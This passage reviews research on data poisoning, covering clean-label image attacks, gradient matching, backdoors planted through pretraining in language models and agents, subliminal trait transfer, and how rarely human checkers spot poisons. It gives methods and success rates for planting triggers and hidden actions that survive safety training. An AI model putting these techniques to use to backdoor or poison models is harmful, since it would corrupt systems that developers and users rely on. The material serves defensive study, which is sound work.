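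The poisons also worked on Cloud AutoML, a Google service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the network or the settings. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, they succeeded just over 15% of the time. In another variation, Huang and colleagues poisoned images from the target's own class to stop the model from recognising the target. This succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials but required poisoning 10% of the dataset.

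### Matching the gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take a graphics processor more than 500 days, while their own method needed less than four hours.

If the attacker could add the target to the training set under the wrong label, its gradient would push the weights in the direction the attacker wants. The checker would reject that label. But the attacker can alter correctly labelled images until their average gradient points the same way:

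∇L(x_t, y_wrong, θ) ≈ (1/P) · Σ ∇L(x_i + Δ_i, y_i, θ)

P is the number of poisons. The length of a gradient varies greatly during training, so Geiping and colleagues matched only its direction. They maximised the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a network with two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a cosine of 1, although the first is ten times as long. When the cosine is 1, any small step that lowers the loss on the poisons also lowers the loss on the target with its wrong label.

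The attacker does this calculation on a single trained network and doesn't need the other contributors' images. The match is exact only for that network's weights, while the victim's weights change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training and found that it stayed positive on average in a run on poisoned data but turned negative after the early phase in a clean run.

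On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a change limit of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a common image network. MetaPoison reached 42.5%, and feature collision in the same set-up reached 1.25%. These averages come from only ten targets, each tested on eight newly trained networks. On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the images by at most 8 per pixel gave an 80% success rate. The attacker in the running example controls twice that share, but 0.05% of ImageNet is still more than 500 images.

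### Backdoors with correct labels

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras and colleagues got backdoors to work with correct labels by making the pictures themselves harder to recognise. In one version, they used an image generator to shift each picture a fifth of the way towards another class. In the other, which worked better, they searched for the small change that most increased a separate model's loss:

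x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), with x′ no further than ε from x

They then added the trigger and kept the correct label, such as "bird". To a network, the picture's own features now suggest some other class, while the trigger appears only in images labelled "bird". Relying on the trigger is therefore the easiest way to lower the training loss.

The researchers checked this explanation by removing the trigger from the poisoned training images. The model's loss on them was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the model had learned little from the birds themselves. A little random noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it fail. Their explanation is that a model can learn to use the trigger on an empty-looking picture without learning to rely on it over the clear features of a real picture.

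Tsipras and colleagues limited the total change to each image to 300, measured as the straight-line distance over all its pixel values. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 5 per value. With a conspicuous black-and-white trigger, just 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the dataset) raised the attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. A much fainter trigger, which shifted pixel values by 16, required at least 300 poisoned images. The attacker could still use the full-strength trigger once the model was in service, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint trigger had exceeded 20%.

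### How well the attacks survive other training settings

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a team led from the University of Maryland ran these attacks through the same tests. The team first repeated four of them under roughly their original conditions, with success rates of 69% to 92%, and then changed one condition at a time.

Most image networks train with data augmentation, using randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each picture. Augmentation cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of the surrounding attack from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so an attacker who wants the model to misread a particular car would need to know the exact photograph in advance. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly altered, including a feature-collision poison that started as a cat and was no longer recognisable.

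The team then set a common change limit of 8 per pixel and chose targets and classes at random. The table gives the success rates. In the fine-tuning tests, the team poisoned 25 of 2,500 images. In the tests that trained a model from scratch, it poisoned 500 of 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 250 of 100,000 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Attack | Original conditions | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unknown network | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet from scratch |
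|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Surrounding the target | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not run | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not run | not run | not run | 26% | 32% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope is a later variant of the surrounding attack. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collision with a picture that contains the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training set. The label-consistent backdoor scored low partly because the rules applied the limit of 8 to the trigger in the training images as well. The faintest trigger Tsipras and colleagues tried was twice as strong as that limit allows.

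The last column matches the running example most closely because TinyImageNet also has 100,000 training images. The attacker altered 250 of them, knew the design of the victim's network, and succeeded in about a third of trials with gradient matching. Each attack had only 25 trials, so the difference between 32% and 44% is three successes. An attacker with 100 images and less knowledge would probably do worse, but it's hard to say by how much. The benchmark found no consistent relationship between success and dataset size when the poisoned share stayed the same.

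Attackers can also prepare for such changes. When Geiping and colleagues designed poisons without accounting for augmentation, the victim's use of it cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Applying random crops and flips during design brought it back up to 91%. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, poisons designed on ResNet-18 worked only 8% of the time on another network, VGG11. Designing them on three types of network at once, including VGG11, raised this to 35%. Unusual training settings therefore protect mainly against attackers who don't expect them.

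An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10, which tried to get 100 pictures of aeroplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, success varied widely with the picture and the intended wrong class. The paper proposes ways to estimate how vulnerable a picture is without running an attack, so that defenders can protect the easiest targets first.

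### Attacks on current vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in text. The older attacks work poorly against these models, but newer ones based on similar ideas can be very effective.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning. Each training example consists of a picture, a question and two answers, one marked as better. A typical poisoned example shows a green traffic light, asks for its colour, and correctly marks "green" as better than "red". Jian and Yang changed only the picture, by at most 8 per pixel. They used gradient matching to choose changes that would make training on the picture push the model towards answering "green" for photographs of red lights.

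After training on data in which 2% of the pairs were poisoned, the model Qwen3-VL-2B classified 98% of unseen red lights as green. This attack needs no trigger, and it affects a whole category of pictures instead of one target. The table compares it with other ways of poisoning the same model.

| What the attacker did | Trump called Biden (2% poisoned) | Red cars called blue (5% poisoned) | Red lights called green (2% poisoned) |
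|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels at random | 2.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Used feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Swapped the better and worse answers | 83.8% | 64% | 98.5% |
| Used the new attack, with correct answers | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98% |

The attack with correct answers was about as effective as the one with false answers, so having to pass a label check would barely have weakened the attack here. The model's scores on two general visual question-answering tests hardly changed. Jian and Yang assumed that the attacker has the model's starting weights, which is realistic because anyone can download Qwen3-VL. The clean training set had about 12,300 pairs, so 2% is roughly 250. Each pair is correct, but 250 questions about green traffic lights from one contributor might look odd to someone who saw them together.

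In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made four models describe people as dogs whenever the picture contained the trigger. They assumed no knowledge of the victim's model. They used an image generator to redraw the most important part of each poisoned picture so that its features resembled those of a picture with the trigger, and they left the caption unchanged. With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate for captions was 84% to 88%, compared with 7% to 15% for five older clean-label methods.

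Guo and colleagues did not limit how much each pixel could change and aimed for pictures that look natural, even if they differ noticeably from the originals. A checker who sees only the altered picture has no original to compare it with, so a natural look may be enough to pass. The attack still requires many altered images. In the running example, 5% of the merged set would be 5,000 images, half of what one contributor supplies. At 2%, which would be 2,000 images, the success rate on one of the four models was about 60%.

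## How ordinary-looking text can mislead a language model

An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness from 120 to 122 without anyone seeing the difference. Almost any edit to text changes a character that people can read, so the change limits used for images have no direct equivalent for text. Instead, the attacker can word a poisoned document to resemble the pages around it, or make a false statement that only an expert would question. Even a bizarre document can go unnoticed if it is one of a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

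Because pretraining text has no labels, a checker can only ask whether a document looks like something that belongs in the dataset.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Rare but bizarre documents are the most thoroughly measured case. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens.

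The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that this behaviour is easy to measure and shows up without fine-tuning. To make each poisoned document, the researchers took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then added the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

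Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times. They tested each model on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely ones. They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

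| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisons | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisons, but on none with 100. With 500, all four models finished with a rise of roughly 355 to 460. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

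Anyone who opened one of these poisoned documents would have seen that something was wrong. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about phosphate in plant cells breaks off into random words and symbols from several languages. So the experiment shows how few documents an attacker needs, not that a careful reader would miss them. Gibberish also rarely survived when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web pages.

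Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text they control into the training set, not producing enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

Suppose a dataset has a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that this is just enough for a backdoor. The assembler then adds another million clean documents. There are still 250 poisoned documents, but their share has fallen from 0.025% to 0.0125%.

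If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the backdoor works as well as before and the extra data adds no protection. If it depends on their share of the dataset, the attack now fails, and the attacker needs 500 poisoned examples to restore it. In that case, large datasets would be safer than small ones against anyone who can contribute only a fixed number of examples.

Souly and colleagues tested this directly by training the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models each with half the normal amount of clean text, the normal amount, and double that amount. The backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and about 100 to 200 in the larger one, regardless of the amount of clean text.

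The same held for other behaviours. In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more of them when many fell into the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

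They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a later fine-tuning experiment, separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the training set even more clearly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to take a hidden extra action once the date reached a chosen year, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently across 161 runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training set. Backdoors became common at about 1,000. Results near the threshold depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data but different random seeds had success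 rates between 23% and 99.7%.

The clean examples helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. A backdoor is easy to notice when the model often takes the hidden action without the trigger. Of the 36 models with a working backdoor whose poisons did not outnumber the clean examples, 31 took the hidden action on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 whose poisons were in the majority.

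### A theory in which the share matters

In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, published results that seem to point the other way. They corrupted a chosen fraction of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, P_poisoned and P_clean are the perplexities of the poisoned model and a matching clean model on the same clean text, and C and a are fitted to the results. Doubling the clean data halves ε. If C and a stay the same, this multiplies the damage by 2^(−a), leaving 71% of it for a = 0.5, 50% for a = 1 and 25% for a = 2.

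In the experiments, a was usually not a whole number, although Halder and colleagues prove that it should be 2 if the training loss changes smoothly with ε. Under that condition, a small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. The damage should therefore grow with ε².

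Their explanation is that some of what a model learns comes from rare examples with a very large influence. They analyse a simplified model, a form of linear regression, in which a cap τ limits the influence of any one example. A low cap throws away part of what the rare clean examples teach. A high cap lets each poison push harder. For one typical distribution of influence, the damage is

scarce data: Δ ≈ K/τ² + k · ε · τ²

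plentiful data: Δ ≈ (A/τ + B · ε · τ)²

where K, k, A and B are constants. The best cap makes the two terms in each line about equal. With scarce data, this happens when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/4), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(1/2). With plentiful data, τ is proportional to ε^(−1/2) and the damage to ε. Doubling the clean data would reduce the damage to 71% in the first situation and to 50% in the second.

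The difference comes from how many clean examples support each thing the model has to learn. Many clean examples outweigh the poison in every case, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm a few clean ones, and then ε determines only how many of the things the model learns are affected.

These results don't refute Souly and colleagues, because they concern a different kind of harm. Halder and colleagues measured general damage, with larger poisoned shares than most attack studies use, and did not test a backdoor. The two findings may even be compatible, because a trigger phrase that appears in no clean document is an extreme case of scarce data. Adding ordinary text brings no example that contradicts the poison. This is an inference from the two papers, and the link between the simplified model and real language models is still a hypothesis. The fitted exponent also changed during training.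 It fell from about 1 towards 0 in smaller models, where the poisoned share would hardly matter, and rose above 1 in larger ones.

Adding more clean data should reduce general damage, but the experiments so far give no reason to expect that it will stop a backdoor. The extra data also makes the poisons harder to find. In the example above, a person who reads 1,000 documents at random has a 22% chance of coming across at least one poison before the dataset doubles and a 12% chance afterwards. If the second million documents come from the same open websites as the first, they may contain more poisons.

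Nobody has tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant at the scale of today's models. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 6 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' study.

### Harder behaviours and later safety training

Writing gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred pretraining documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that developers do before release. In their German-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

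In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. Only the pretraining data was poisoned. Every model then went through three clean stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

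These poisons looked much more ordinary than the gibberish. A language model wrote them as many kinds of technical documents, such as change logs and forum answers, and each mentioned the link between trigger and command as if it were a routine fact. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was a company's name in a folder path, which could easily occur in a real request.

The table gives the success rates after all three clean stages, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if at least one contained the command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

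| Parameters | Company name in a folder path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later training did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. Ordinary prose also worked much better than the more obvious method of planting sample conversations in which an assistant runs the command. With the folder trigger, that method succeeded 3.2% of the time in the 4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned way of responding but leave a supposed fact in place because they never contradict it. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

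This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, a share of 0.1% and 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare characters, in single runs, success fell from 20% with the full amount to 0.8% with a tenth of it and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so a trace of the backdoor remained, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. Because every training set had the same 100 billion tokens, these runs cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

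*ToxScreen* (2026) compared several backdoors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent link between a model's size and how easily it was poisoned. One backdoor that stopped models from refusing requests worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly at 4 billion and below. Another, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked in four models of up to 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. A constant of 250 documents, measured for one simple behaviour, is therefore a poor guide to how many a different attack would need.

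### Medical misinformation

An attacker who wants a model to repeat falsehoods doesn't need a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, a team led by Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, tested this by planting false medical articles in the Pile, a text collection that includes material from the medical database PubMed.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that the model's harmful content increased by 4.8% when researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles. The team generated 150,000 such articles with AI within 24 hours, and at that rate 2,000 would take about 20 minutes.

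The poisoned share is about six times the smallest share that produced a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study, and the number of documents is eight times as large. The model gives bad answers 4.8% more often, which is a different kind of effect from a backdoor that either works or doesn't. The increase is modest, but it can matter when people ask about vaccines. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government health agency AHRQ, warns that even a small amount of such text could endanger patients.

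A doctor who read one of these articles could probably tell that it was false. A checker without medical expertise might not, because the article contains no strange string to notice and the web has plenty of sincere misinformation about vaccines. Even the doctor couldn't tell from the text whether the author was an attacker or just mistaken.

Some of the effect may also fade before release. The praise for companies that Graf and colleagues planted lost most of its effect on their largest model during instruction tuning. This doesn't show whether false medical claims would fade as much, because the two experiments measured different things.

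### A preference passed on through numbers

A checker who knows the subject can at least object to a false statement. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a case with nothing to object to. They found that a language model can pass a preference to another model through text that has no connection with it, such as lists of numbers, and called this *subliminal learning*. The experiment has four steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated with open models:

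1. A model, the teacher, receives an instruction that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, is fine-tuned on these lists. It never sees the instruction about wolves.
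4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Before training, Nief and colleagues' student model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. This rose to as much as 50.4% when they trained and tested it with its default instruction, a short text placed before every conversation. It reached 97.9% when the instruction called the model ChatGPT during both training and testing. Preferences for some animals, such as the dolphin, did not transfer at all. Other experiments have produced the effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), capabilities and backdoors can also pass between models this way.

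The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose both start from weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. For some input, let J be the list of numbers that gives how strongly the output depends on each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J · δ, and one training step that reduces this gap moves the student's weights by

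η · (J · δ) · J

where η is the step size. Multiplying this movement by δ gives η · (J · δ)², which is never negative. So the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the input was about.

If a model has two weights, with δ = (0.1, 0.2) and J = (1, 1), the teacher's and student's outputs differ by 0.3. With a step size of 0.5, both of the student's weights rise by 0.15, even though the training data contained only an output. This moves the student in roughly the teacher's direction and changes anything else that depends on those weights, perhaps including its answer to a question about animals. In an unrelated model, the same weights serve different functions, so there is no reason to expect a similar step to produce the same preference.

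This argument leaves a lot open. In the wolf experiment, the teacher has an extra instruction instead of different weights. The calculation also doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, or explain why it works for wolves but fails for dolphins.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific account. They compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction and took the average difference:

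v = average of (activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral one)

Adding such a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations changes its behaviour much as the instruction does. Blank and colleagues found that fine-tuning gives the student a vector in nearly the same direction. When they removed the steering vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the training numbers, the preference almost stopped passing to the student. When they added the vector and left out the instruction, the preference still passed. Removing the student's own vector after training eliminated more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

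This also explains the failures. In a test with 16 animals, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and those four preferences did not pass to the student either. As a side effect, the vector seems to change which numbers the model picks, and these changes differ from model to model. Filtering out every mention of the animal does not remove them.

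Nief and colleagues are more sceptical. They attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a compact correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Under the default instruction, the preference for wolves passed on best at ranks of 32 and 64 and less well at higher and lower ranks. It disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. It also depended on using the same standing instruction in training and testing. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 19.9% with the ChatGPT instruction and 12.9% with no instruction.

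The two teams agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of three models. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one side sees the need for low-rank training as a sign of an artefact, and the other sees it as part of the mechanism. The distinction matters less to a defender, because many teams use LoRA to save money. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through a service whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

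Using a student model different from the teacher lowers the risk but may not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which a trait passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, with 30 favourite colours, that the student may also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's exact preference can miss the change. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that if a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly when each student became the teacher of the next.

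## What manual label inspection catches and misses

Manual inspection can miss a poisoned example in two ways. People usually check only a sample of a large dataset, so they may never see the example. A checker may also see it and find nothing wrong. Checking more examples makes it more likely that someone will see a poisoned one, but this helps little if nobody can recognise it.

### The odds of catching one poison

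The chance of catching at least one poison depends on the poisoned share f, the sample size n, and the chance d that a checker who sees a poison recognises it. A randomly chosen example has a probability of f·d of being a poison that the checker recognises. The chance that this happens at least once in n examples is

1 − (1 − f·d)^n

In the running example, f is 0.001 for the merged set and 0.01 for the bad contributor's images. The table compares checkers who recognise every poisoned image with checkers who recognise one in 50.

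| Images checked | Every poison recognised (d = 1) | One in 50 recognised (d = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the merged set | 63% | 2% |
| 1,000 from the bad contributor | over 99.9% | 18% |
| All 100,000 | 100% | 87% |

Checkers who recognise every poison need to inspect about 3,000 images from the merged set for a 95% chance of catching one. If they recognise only 2% of poisons (d = 0.02), they need about 150,000, which is more than the dataset contains. Someone who checked all 100,000 images would find two of the 100 poisons on average and would have a 13% chance of finding none. The assembler can choose the sample size n and can sometimes raise f, the fraction of poisons in the images sampled, by choosing where to look. But the attacker mostly controls d, and if d is zero, no sample is large enough to catch a poison.

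The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a poisoned example. Someone who can't see a small pixel change in one image probably can't see it in the next fifty either, so the table may overstate how much large samples help.

For a clean-label attack, d is zero if the checker does only the usual check of whether the label fits. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends label checks against mislabelled poisons but warns that clean-label poisons defeat them. The checker can catch a clean-label poison only by noticing something other than a wrong label.

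### Checking each source separately

If the assembler already suspects the bad contributor and draws its entire sample of 1,000 images from that contributor, the chance of catching a poisoned image rises from 2% to 18%. Without a suspect, it has to divide the sample among all ten contributors. Taking 100 images from each would yield one poisoned image on average, the same as taking 1,000 at random from the merged set, so the split alone doesn't improve the odds.

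Sampling by source also helps in other ways. Checkers can examine some contributors more heavily if the source register gives a reason to, and they can properly check a small source that a random sample would barely touch. Most usefully, a checker who looks at one source at a time sees its poisoned examples closer together, and a repeated oddity is easier to notice than a single one.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports an experiment that shows how much repetition can matter. Three software engineers with at least four years of Python experience searched three sets of 375 code samples. About 5% of the samples in each set contained a trigger. The engineers knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like.

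| Trigger | Poisons found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The same piece of code every time | 100% | 44 minutes |
| Varied pieces of code built from one grammar | 89% | 67 minutes |
| Small changes spread through each program | 4% | 126 minutes |

One engineer noticed the repeated code only after seeing the same exception handler three times, then found the other copies with the editor's search function. With the spread-out changes, the same engineer saw no pattern and marked messy code as poisoned. About 97% of the samples the three engineers flagged in that set seem to have been clean. The paper describes this figure as the share of clean samples wrongly flagged, but the detection rates make sense only if it is the share of flagged samples that were clean.

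In the running example, a random sample of 375 images from the merged set has less than a 1% chance of containing three or more poisons, compared with 72% for 375 images from the bad contributor. Sampling 375 images from each of the ten contributors means checking 3,750 images. A random 3,750 from the merged set would contain just as many poisons, but they would be scattered among all 3,750 images instead of grouped in one contributor's 375. Either way, seeing several poisons helps only if they have something visible in common.

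### Picking one poison out of five

Several researchers have shown people a few examples and asked them to find the poisoned one. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through an image generator that adds pictures to small training sets. They put the trigger into the generator's internal description of a picture, so it doesn't appear as a distinct mark in the finished image.

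In one study, 20 participants learned what backdoor triggers typically look like, then tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. On average, the participants chose the wrong image in 80.2% of groups, compared with the 80% expected from guessing.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, ran a similar test with text, asking 34 students, about half of them in computer science, to choose the least natural of five texts. The paper's attack targets shared add-ons for language models, but a checker could come across the same kinds of text in a training set.

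In the crudest case, a passage about a property contract ended with a demand in capital letters to show all the private items, and 33 of the 34 students picked it. When the researchers replaced the demand with "See official website for more details", only 15 picked it. When the trigger was a question about a topic, such as Joe Biden, the students did worse than chance.

Someone who doesn't recognise the poison still has a one-in-five chance of picking it. If c is the share of correct picks, then c = d + (1 − d)/5, so d = (c − 0.2)/0.8. This converts the results into rough values for the sampling formula:

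| Poison | Correct picks | Estimated d | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in capitals that doesn't fit the text | 97.1% | 0.96 | Chen and colleagues |
| The same trigger, reworded to fit | 44.1% | 0.30 | Chen and colleagues |
| Another trigger sentence, reworded to fit | 23.5% | 0.04 | Chen and colleagues |
| Ordinary question on a chosen topic | below 20% | about 0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Image with a hidden trigger | 19.8% | about 0 | Xiang and colleagues |

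Each text result is based on 34 answers, so the true value behind an estimate of 0.04 could easily be zero. The students also judged only the inputs. A question about Biden is unremarkable by itself, but a labeller who also saw a hostile answer to it would have more evidence that the example was poisoned.

### Checking labels and looking for odd wording

A high score for correct labels can also mean that the checkers saw hardly any poisoned examples. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced words in correctly labelled sentences with near-synonyms to bring the sentences' features close to those of a target sentence. Three annotators then checked the labels of 300 random examples from the poisoned training sets and judged 99% to 100% of them correct, compared with 71% to 93% for two older attacks that change labels.

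The clean-label poisons made up only 0.3% to 0.7% of the training data, so 300 random examples would contain just one or two. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that the poisons got past the annotators. Gan and colleagues attribute the result partly to how few poisons the attack needs.

In their other test, a better measure of recognition, they mixed 40 poisons with 160 clean texts and asked three annotators which ones a machine had written. The annotators' F1 score, which reflects both missed poisons and false alarms, was 51% to 68%, depending on the dataset. Random guessing would give at most about 50%. For poisons with a rare word inserted, the F1 score was 81% to 87%.

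The annotators evidently noticed something in the news dataset, where the score was 68%. One poisoned article replaced "a broadcast conference is told" with "a transmission meeting is told" and "developing" nations with "developed" ones. An editor might question either change, but a labeller who only sorts articles by subject could accept both.

A fluent sentence can still have the wrong label, though. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) starts from sentences with plainly wrong labels, such as a negative review marked positive. It replaces one word or part of a word at a time until the sentence no longer contains the trigger but still reads fluently. If the finished sentence still sounds negative, an ordinary label check could catch it.

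### Would professional labellers do better?

None of these studies tested paid labellers during a routine label check. The volunteers knew there was a poison to find, and in the five-choice tests one example in every group was poisoned. A working labeller expects ordinary mistakes at most. On the other hand, most of the volunteers were not specialists, and the researchers who chose the poisons wanted to show that their attack was hard to see.

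Students are probably reasonable stand-ins for experts when pixel changes are close to the limit of human vision, because expertise doesn't help people see an invisible change. Subject knowledge could matter much more for code, news articles or medical scans.

The closest test of professionals on images is *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), which used an image generator to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. These were test images, not training data, and the changes were in exactly the areas that radiologists examine. Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones.

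Some of those figures are less impressive once false alarms are counted. The least experienced specialist identified 44% of the altered images but failed to recognise 39% of the genuine ones as real, which is little better than guessing. The best specialist identified 71% and failed to recognise only 6% of the genuine ones. Even at that rate, checking 1,000 images from the merged set in the running example would produce about 60 false alarms, with only one poisoned image to find.

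People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of trials. It cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

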